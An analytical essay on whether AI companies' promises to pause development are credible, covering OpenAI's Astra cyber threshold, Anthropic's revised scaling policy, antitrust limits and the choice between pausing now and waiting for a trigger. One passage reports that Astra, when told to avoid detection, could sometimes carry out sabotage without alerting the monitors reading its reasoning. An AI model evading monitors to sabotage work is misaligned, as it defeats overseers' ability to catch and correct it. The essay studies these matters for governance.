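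OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

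Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have argued that these results didn't meet the Critical definition, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", because a browser and an operating system aren't many. It declared the threshold met anyway, which counts against the prediction that companies will always interpret thresholds in their own favor. However, the declaration was less disruptive for OpenAI on 1 September than it would have been on 7 August, because by September the company had built most of the new safeguards, restarted its large training run and prepared the model for release.

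#### Which safeguards OpenAI cited

OpenAI wanted to prevent attacks by users and attacks that Astra might start on its own. To prevent attacks by users, it improved Astra's refusal training, used automated filters and restricted access. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the refusals, which is why OpenAI also uses the filters.

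With its ordinary settings, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that asked it to write an attack demonstrating a flaw, compared with 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, a program for security defenders. OpenAI initially offered its advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

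To guard against Astra acting on its own, OpenAI isolated it from other systems, encrypted saved copies of it, and required each version to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. Automated monitors read the model's reasoning and can interrupt its work. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI therefore relied partly on a weakening safeguard. It also cites better alignment, since Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor in tests.

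#### Whether development stopped

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, though training and tests that already met the new security requirements could continue.

OpenAI can defend this as consistent with its framework, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls the morning after its finding. But that wording makes the rule weak, because a company can specify safeguards long before it has built them. OpenAI also had not published the update it had expected to make before reaching this level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

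The requirement to keep risk low during development is stronger and probably explains more of what OpenAI paused. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused great cost and delays to its research. It prioritized safety and alignment work when moving jobs to the new, more secure systems. However, OpenAI's leaders decided when the safeguards were good enough, on the advice of its own safety group.

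OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning. Even if that whole period had been a delay, it would have been short given the pace of progress. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 17 percent in 27 days. A new internal model that OpenAI had been training since 28 August soon achieved unprecedented results on the company's benchmarks.

#### The UK's test in December

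OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra, which was in use by November, as Critical. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on its hardest simulated company network and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The network was hardened, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models broke in without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April.

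The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The result still strongly supports OpenAI's Critical rating, as the institute concluded, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards work. The result also came almost three months after Astra's release. OpenAI released Astra during the weeks when the institute had stopped its highest-risk cyber tests. If OpenAI had needed an outside body to confirm the rating before acting, the confirmation would have come far too late.

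### The cryptography findings, December 2026

In the most recent episode, a government asked companies to pause. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the New York Times reported in early December that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages, payments and passwords.

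Neither company had a threshold for discoveries about the mathematics that protects computer systems. Even OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns attacks on the systems themselves. The companies did not declare that a model had crossed any threshold, and they did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

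The danger here comes from the findings as well as the model. Once others know a mathematical idea, a company can't withdraw it as it could a model, so restricting access to the findings makes sense. Whether to stop the research is less clear. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing down, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If others will soon find the same weaknesses, defenders need to know about them first. But the argument is weaker if only a few companies have models that can find them, since continued research could then create the danger sooner.

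### How often the response was a halt

| Episode | New safeguards | Limits on access | Delay or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Third-level protections | None announced | None announced |
| ChatGPT agent | Safeguards for the High level | None announced | None announced |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to the later Fable models | Selected partners only | No general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stronger refusals, monitoring and security | Advanced cyber work for selected testers at first | Some training and internal work stopped for weeks, and parts of the release came later |
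| Cryptography findings | Promised, against new attacks | Findings restricted | None announced |

The companies added or promised safeguards in all five episodes and limited access in three. They stopped some training in only one. In that episode, OpenAI was also responding partly to the Hugging Face attack, so nobody can tell how much training it would have paused because of the Critical threshold alone. Anthropic's November 2026 declaration that it had met its automated-research threshold could count as a sixth case, but its policy did not require a halt, and the delays it announced later that month were not triggered by a threshold.

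These five cases are very little evidence. Astra is the only one in which a company declared that a model had definitely met a threshold tied to a halt. In the two 2025 cases, the companies acted as a precaution, and the Mythos Preview and cryptography cases involved no published threshold. The record also omits any case in which a company wrongly decided that a model fell below a threshold. For example, OpenAI judged that Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement, although it solved 78 percent of a set of research-debugging tasks, most of them real problems that had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days. If that judgment was wrong, Astra also crossed the self-improvement threshold, and the five cases don't include it.

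Supporters of these policies can reply that the lack of halts doesn't mean the policies failed. A conditional pause is supposed to stop development only when the safeguards aren't ready, so a company that reaches a threshold with its safeguards in place has followed the policy. The case of Claude Opus 4 fits this argument well, because Anthropic had prepared the protections before it needed them. The Astra episode also supports it, since OpenAI stopped the work that its new controls didn't yet cover and restarted it later.

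The reply depends on the safeguards being ready, and the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can get this wrong. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High, with safeguards that it considered sufficient. Its framework also required protection against a misaligned High model in large-scale internal use. But OpenAI did not then monitor every research job in which models used tools, and the internal test where the models did the damage lacked the public product's safeguards.

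## Whether a promise to pause can be believed

A company benefits from a promise to pause as soon as it makes one. Critics may trust it more, safety-minded researchers may agree to work there, and governments may see less need to regulate it. The promise disadvantages the company only if the trigger is met, when stopping may let competitors overtake it. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if someone sincerely prefers it at the start but will want to abandon it when it is time to act.

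In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up the ability to back out, because it makes their promises and threats believable. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. A company that can rewrite its promise to pause whenever it likes has kept the ability to back out, so others have less reason to believe it.

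### An illustrative example

Suppose a company is four months ahead of its competitors. A promise to pause would bring it goodwill worth 20 points, and it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the trigger will be met. The pause would last either 2 or 12 months, with equal odds, depending on how hard the safeguards are to build. The company would lose 10 points for each month of the pause as competitors caught up and then moved ahead. It also cares about safety, so it values the pause itself at 15 points. If it broke the promise, it would lose trust worth 30 points.

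The pause would last seven months on average and lose the company 70 points, or 55 net. When the company makes the promise, it expects to gain 20 − 0.2 × 55 = 9 points even if it keeps its word, so it can promise in good faith. But if the trigger is met, the company loses 55 points by pausing and only 30 by breaking the promise.

| Situation when the trigger comes | Result of pausing | Result of breaking the promise |
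|---|---|---|
| The pause will last 2 months | −5 | −30 |
| The pause will last 2 or 12 months, with equal odds | −55 | −30 |
| The length is equally uncertain, but competitors pause too | +1 | −30 |

(In the last row, the company loses only 2 points a month from delayed sales.)

With these numbers, a company pausing alone keeps its promise only if it expects the pause to last less than four and a half months, so its promise is least believable for the dangers that take longest to fix.

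### The promise Anthropic made

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the best-documented real promise to pause. Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during a pause. Anthropic expected most later changes to the policy to be incremental, such as adding a safety level. In a footnote, it rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because accepting it could lead to a "race to the bottom".

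In a document welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its own policy "unilaterally". In October 2024 it added an exception in case competitors were careless, but in March 2025 it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

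### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason was that if it paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

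Anthropic doubted that it could meet the policy's higher standards alone. It cited RAND's judgment that nobody can currently protect a model against the most capable state attackers, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, led the rewrite and gives his personal reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build security against state attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds, though he doesn't think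 Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic had paused alone without convincing evidence of the danger, it would have looked deluded and helped its competitors raise money and recruit, rather than alerting the world as some people hoped. He adds that the leader in a race is often the most credible person to propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has described some in a private document, but he has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a good rule in advance. A private document also can't reassure outsiders, because they can't tell whether the company is following it.

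### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and performance reviews to keep people working toward them. He compares the change to a runner who runs faster by trying to beat a personal record rather than the world record. There is a little evidence for this, since Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could build a better internal search for jailbreaks by January 2027, but reported finishing almost three months early.

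If Anthropic goes ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain in its risk reports what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

An appendix to the policy still foresees delays in some circumstances:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
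| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying as needed |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table omits what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong safeguards, so it has not promised any delay. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

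This gap became important in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-research threshold. Amodei says the leading companies are usually only months apart, so a clear lead is hard to establish. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Zvi quotes an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

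In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger replies that he had said only where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka objects that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter says people made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such claims, but is surprised by how few specific examples he has seen.

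Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavorable. He added that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this, saying that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgment in making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He rejected the claim about regulation because he thinks Anthropic meant its policy to show that such rules could work and so make them easier to enact.

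Other defenders put more weight on the result. Kaplan denied that Anthropic had made a U-turn and said it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models. Karnofsky says he never expected these policies to produce a substantial voluntary pause. In an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, he hoped the policies could build a broad consensus for pausing under certain conditions, which could lead to regulation.

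Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy and announced the change, so it did not violate the policy's text. But it had led readers to expect incremental changes, and it removed the promise before the situation it feared had arisen. Critics are right that people who relied on the promise received much less than Anthropic had led them to expect.

Anthropic may still have been right to drop the promise. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right, but that the company should still face consequences for breaking its word. Williams and Freund compare three options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise and using its exception for careless competitors, or dropping the promise and explaining why. They prefer the last, because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added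 a lot. Karnofsky also thinks that waiting until the last moment to drop the promise would have sent a worse signal to other companies.

### What the episode shows

The episode suggests that Anthropic's leaders will put their current judgment ahead of an earlier rule, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to risk. They kept the safeguards already in place, and in November they delayed training their next model by at least six weeks, although no promise required it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors don't always punish caution. But even the company in the example would accept a pause as short as six weeks. Zvi had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost, and this delay hardly qualifies.

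Voluntary commitments worked better when the goal was achievable. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the old policy. Researchers had to develop the filters, and other teams had to build them into products, handle customers' complaints and agree on exemptions. A public goal backed by the company's leaders helped keep them all working on the problem. The same policy failed when keeping the promise might have meant stopping for years. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and the odds fell to about zero after Anthropic rewrote the policy.

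The episode is weaker evidence about competition. Anthropic says no careless competitor had yet put it in the position it feared, so the expectation of competition was enough to end the promise. But a company that expected a pause to be expensive for other reasons, such as lost sales, might have made the same choice, and one case isn't enough to tell these motives apart. Karnofsky believes more broadly that no frontier company will pause alone for a significant time because of a policy like this. OpenAI halted some training in August 2026, but only for weeks, which does little to refute him.

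### Outside checks and penalties

A company can make its promise to pause more believable by publishing precise criteria and letting outsiders check whether it follows them. Embedded evaluators can make a secret violation much harder. But an inspector would have had nothing to uncover when Anthropic removed its promise, because the promise was public and the company announced the removal.

Publicity did slow the change. Karnofsky first pushed for the new policy in February 2025, a year before it took effect. He also describes employees objecting to changes in the filters because Anthropic would have to explain them in its next public report. Anthropic must also share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees (until July 2026, with all staff who had regular clearance), which makes it harder for executives to hide a problem. These checks make it harder to weaken a promise quietly,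 but they do little to stop leaders who openly decide that the promise was a mistake.

A penalty could make that decision less attractive. In the example, an additional penalty of more than 25 points would make the company pause. California's fines for violating a published safety framework are too small for this, and a company can change its framework first. Under a stronger arrangement, the company would deposit a large sum with an independent trustee and lose the money if it trained past a threshold without the required safeguards. The contract would have to prevent the company from changing the terms on its own.

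The trustee would still need to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, often on ambiguous evidence. A larger deposit would make the company try harder to show that the model hadn't, so a penalty meant to enforce the pause could make the company test less honestly. The company might also have to pause when almost everyone agreed that pausing was a mistake, just as an army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat even if it should. Exceptions would help, but each one would give the company another way to avoid pausing.

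A company can also reduce how much it would lose by pausing. If it lost 6 points each month in the example instead of 10, it would lose 27 points by pausing, slightly less than by breaking its promise. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to plan its finances for a pause could have had this effect, but version 3.0 has no such pledge. Savings would help with lost revenue but wouldn't stop competitors from catching up.

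### Promises that depend on competitors

If competitors stop too, the largest cost of a pause disappears, as the last row of the example shows. A promise to pause if others do is therefore easier to believe than a promise to pause alone. (OpenAI uses the same logic in reverse when it reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor does without them.)

But the condition may rarely hold. Suppose a company has five competitors, each with an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards that it can demonstrate. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five meet the condition is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Companies also know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic could instead promise to pause unless it had evidence that competitors were careless, but Karnofsky worries that this could commit the company to a very costly pause that nobody thought was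 a good idea.

Companies may also disagree about whether they want a joint pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer joint restraint to a race, but each gains by cheating. Karnofsky doesn't think this describes AI development, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a leader's pause as an opportunity. If such a company would rather race than agree to stay in second place, a conditional promise gives it no reason to pause, and a government would have to compel it.

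#### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products could qualify, because customers would have to wait for them. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

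A company may generally decide on its own to stop, but agreeing with competitors to stop creates legal risk. A public statement that one company will pause if the others do could look like an invitation to agree. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

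The filing doesn't show that the subscribers are right, since leaders can express similar opinions without agreeing on anything. But the threat of such lawsuits could discourage companies from discussing the details a joint pause needs, such as a common threshold and a date for resuming. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

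Guidance might be enough to let companies share test results. It would give less protection to an agreement to stop training, which restricts competition much more directly. A law requiring every company to pause would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

### A pledge among researchers

Employees could also make the promise themselves. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop working on more capable models for at least K months, which would take effect only if at least N employees at each frontier company signed. The post doesn't specify K or N. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The initial list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

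Organizers would first survey researchers on whether they would accept any version of the pledge. They would then build a secure website where people signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The site would show the number of signers at each company, without identifying the companies, and would publish the signers' names only if the pledge took effect. Nobody would have to walk out alone, and a signer who stayed at work after the names came out would be breaking a public promise.

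Because every company must reach N signers, the workforce least willing to sign can block the pledge. The post illustrates the public tally with three companies that have 27, 98 and 125 signers. If N were 100, the pledge would not take effect despite 250 signatures. If N were 25, it would take effect, but one company might lose only 27 researchers.

Signers would also give up little until the total came close to N. The post's proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, and many might do so once a walkout looked likely. Those who walked out could lose their jobs, and H-1B visa holders would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face further consequences. The organizers would also have to verify each signer's employer without revealing who the signer was, and the post acknowledges that there is probably no risk-free way to authenticate a work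 email address.

The AI workers who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter did not promise to give up any pay, so the letter is little evidence that they would join a walkout.

A walkout might also achieve less each year. One commenter suggests that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The post replies that companies are generally thought to still need their researchers, but accepts that a walkout may soon no longer be able to have a major effect. In August 2026, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and the company could keep running Claude during a walkout.

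## Waiting for a trigger compared with pausing now

AI companies may find it harder to stop later than today, so a plan to pause later needs an advantage that offsets this. People who favor waiting expect a later pause to have wider support and do more good, while those who favor pausing now doubt that it would begin in time, or at all.

### The case for waiting

Defenders of conditional pauses argued in 2023 that most people can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, even if they think the danger is far off or will never arrive. A ban on models more powerful than GPT-4 would require such people to give something up immediately.

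Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress think tank, make a similar argument about automated AI research. Some of the disagreement over whether to slow it down comes from different predictions about how far automation can go and how much it will speed up progress. A concrete threshold might let both sides accept the same rule without agreeing on those predictions. Even some campaigners for an immediate pause make a conditional demand. In July 2026, organizers planned a march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to ask their leaders to promise to pause if other companies did.

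Wide support for a rule doesn't guarantee support for applying it. Even the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed.

Waiting also lets people keep benefiting from better models until danger appears. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. One reply, in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, is that a pause in training would leave existing chatbots running. The public would lose only the improvements from new models, but those could include the cures Amodei hopes for.

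Another advantage of waiting is that safety researchers can learn more from capable models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general-purpose model to experiment on, and mostly did theoretical work or toy experiments. Amodei compares slowing down in 2023, when models were much weaker, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the debate over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, one defender of later pauses similarly argued that a global pause in 2023 would have prevented almost no catastrophic risk, and would have sacrificed research that a pause at Anthropic's original thresholds would have allowed.

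In 2023, it was a good argument against pausing that researchers would learn more from later models, but this argument has become weaker. Amodei now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and gives this as a reason to slow down. Someone who still wants to wait before pausing has to argue that next year's models would teach researchers enough to justify the added danger.

#### Saving the time for later

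A pause now may also leave less time for a later one, because if the United States stops alone, it can wait only about as long as its lead over China lasts. The AI Futures Project puts the lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. Political will may be limited too, but it could grow as the evidence of danger becomes clearer, so a later pause might last longer. *Stop AI now*, which favors stopping, concedes that a unilateral pause can last only a few months or years, and that nobody can count on solving the problem by then.

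*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the timing. A pause has to begin before the risk passes a ceiling, last long enough to keep the risk below the ceiling once development resumes, and end before the developer loses its lead. In simplified form, the shortest pause that works is

δ = ln(h / c) / r

Here h is the monthly risk at a later stage of development if there is no pause, c is the ceiling, and r measures how much lasting protection each month of safety research provides. If h is three times c and r is 0.1, the pause has to last 11 months. If r is 0.2 because researchers have better models to study, five and a half months are enough. A developer with an eight-month lead could complete only the shorter pause without losing its lead.

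In the paper's example, a pause reduces the chance of catastrophe most, by 47.9 percentage points, if it begins in month 9.2. The best start that meets the constraints on risk and lead is month 13.5, which reduces the chance by 43.2 points. Any later start fails because the risk has already passed the risk ceiling. Some waiting helps in this example, but a real regulator would have trouble recognizing the last safe date.

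An extreme version of waiting is to build dangerous AI first and make it safe just before release. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticizes this strategy, which the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available as "plan C". Safety-minded companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, then use their lead to work on safety. Vitalik thinks this is in practice the same as openly racing for dominance, since both plans assume that the right people will win. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as ranking plan C below both a mutual pause that includes governments, his first choice, and a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

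### The case for pausing now

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that a pause triggered by evidence of danger could come too late even if the evidence is accurate. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff, where the driver shouldn't wait until the edge to brake because the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

International agreements are especially slow, because countries can take years to negotiate one and may then give themselves more time before it takes effect. One critic in the debate over version 3.0 would ideally have halted progress at about the level of ability expected in early 2027, but wanted to stop as soon as possible because the world was nowhere near coordinating a halt by then. So a person can agree with defenders of waiting about the ideal date and still want to pause now.

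In 2023, defenders of conditional pauses replied to a similar argument by saying that they also wanted to start work on the rules immediately. Starting early would help with drafting and negotiation, but the halt would still take time once a model met the trigger. The time available could be short. Another participant in the 2023 debate thought an AI reliable enough to be a great general assistant would be a tiny step from one that would make a great chief executive.

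Testers may also miss that a model has crossed the threshold, or the company may dispute that it has. Westover adds that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgment under strong pressure to let development continue.

#### Growing interests

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) responds to people who want to delay a pause until AI matches human ability and can help with safety research. It argues that such AI would be so valuable that companies and their lobbyists would fight much harder against a pause. The AI would also speed up capability research, probably more than safety research, because researchers can measure capability gains more easily. If one person with such a model could do work that used to take a team of PhDs, a government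 enforcing a pause would also have to monitor many more people.

This is a strong objection to waiting for human-level AI. It matters less for a lower trigger that models would meet soon, but pausing earlier would also mean losing some of the better research that waiting is supposed to allow.

#### Whether an early pause makes a later one easier

Grace (2026), in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, doubts that society has a fixed amount of "pausing credit". Many people think a pause is impossible, so they don't support one. A successful pause would show them that it can be done, and leave institutions and experience that governments could use again. Grace also argues that nobody should attempt such an important action for the first time when it matters most.

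Commenters on the post disagreed about this. One noted that COVID-19 lockdowns caused a backlash, which may make it harder for governments to impose them again. Another replied that a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people's lives. A third thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one, since it could let China catch up without clearly reducing any immediate risk. Commenters also cited the US government's recent controls on Anthropic's Fable as evidence that the government can act quickly. That is encouraging, but it is much easier to stop the public from using a model than to stop a company from developing the next one.

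The pandemic comparison suggests that people's opinion of the first pause would matter more for later pauses than the practice gained from it. The first pause would probably make the next one easier if it produced a visible result, such as better security at every company, but it could give opponents their best argument if it produced none.

#### Pausing alone, with a way back

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a less risky version of pausing now, which puts a condition on ending the pause instead of on starting it. The company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its example doesn't lead others to pause.

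Irving also questions whether a company would agree more readily to a conditional promise than to a pause. To keep the promise, it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies rarely do. A pause already under way is easier for everyone to see. Westover similarly thinks that accepting the loss now would show that a company is serious, which a promise to stop later can't do. However, a company that resumes after a few months would have lost part of its lead, and its rivals might wait for it to give up.

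#### Stopping too much or too little

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace argues that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little. She thinks there is little risk that people would stop AI development and not restart it for an extremely long time, because they are unlikely to forget something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never being warm again.

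The analogy assumes that the fire has already started, which defenders of waiting dispute. But it helps explain why the two sides draw different conclusions from the same uncertainty. If an unnecessary pause would delay benefits by a year, while failing to pause when necessary could kill everyone, a fairly small chance of danger is enough to justify the pause. The calculation changes if the pause would also let a less careful developer take the lead.

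### People who reject both kinds of pause

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, thinks the world is unlikely to achieve a global pause that does what its supporters want. Even if it could, she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. This objection applies to a long worldwide halt whether it begins now or at a trigger, but has much less force against a temporary limit on a handful of American companies.

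*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* describes a pause as a dominated strategy, meaning each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Pausing isn't dominated for a company or country that fears losing control of AI and would stop if it knew the others had.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, worries about losing momentum. Progress depends heavily on growing investment, and investors scare easily, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter" from which the field would struggle to recover. wolajacy also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. People who don't share that judgment have little reason to accept the conclusion, but the point about investment is a useful warning. A limit that lets companies keep selling their products should frighten investors less than a complete halt.

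Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this doesn't affect his views. He argues that if the leading companies paused now, others would catch up, and the leaders would lose the advantage that lets them be careful. But he wants companies to use their lead to delay "whenever a risky situation comes up", which is an informal conditional pause.

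Leicht, like Amodei, rejects a pause but not a slowdown. He thinks halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, but he is open to adjusting the speed of development as the risks change.

### Comparing the two plans with numbers

A conditional pause works only if people notice that a model has met the trigger, someone with authority declares it, and development then stops in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a binding rule is already in place and the chances of these steps are 80, 80 and 60 percent. The chance that all three succeed is

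0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384

or about 38 percent. Multiplying the figures assumes that the steps are independent. They may not be, since a company that tests its models honestly is probably also more likely to declare the result and stop. With the same three figures, the true chance could be anywhere from 20 percent, if the failures never coincide, to 60 percent, if they coincide as much as possible.

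Stopping in time is the weakest step, so it has the most room for improvement. Guaranteeing a halt after every declaration would raise the total to 64 percent, while perfect testing would raise it only to 48 percent.

A pause now doesn't require anyone to detect a trigger, but someone still has to persuade companies or governments to stop. To compare the plans, suppose a pause at the trigger would lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and a pause now would lower it by 12 because researchers would have weaker models to study. Suppose also that the lost benefits and smaller lead would be as bad as 2 points of extra risk for the later pause and 4 points for the earlier one.

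The trigger plan is then worth 0.384 × (20 − 2), or 6.9 points. A pause now would be worth 12 − 4 = 8 points if it happened, so an attempt to bring it about would need an 86 percent chance of success to be worth as much as waiting. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Value of the trigger plan | Value of a pause now, if it happens | Chance of success needed for a pause now |
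|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 6.9 | 8 | 86% |
| Only a 50 percent chance that anyone adopts the trigger rule | 3.5 | 8 | 43% |
| A pause now lowers the risk by 20 points | 6.9 | 16 | 43% |
| Only a 20 percent chance of stopping in time | 2.3 | 8 | 29% |
| Only a 20 percent chance of stopping in time, and a pause now lowers the risk by 20 points | 2.3 | 16 | 14% |

With the original figures, waiting is better unless a pause now is very likely to succeed. With those in the last row, a one-in-seven chance of success is enough to favor pausing now. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether development would stop in time after a trigger, and how much researchers could achieve with today's models.

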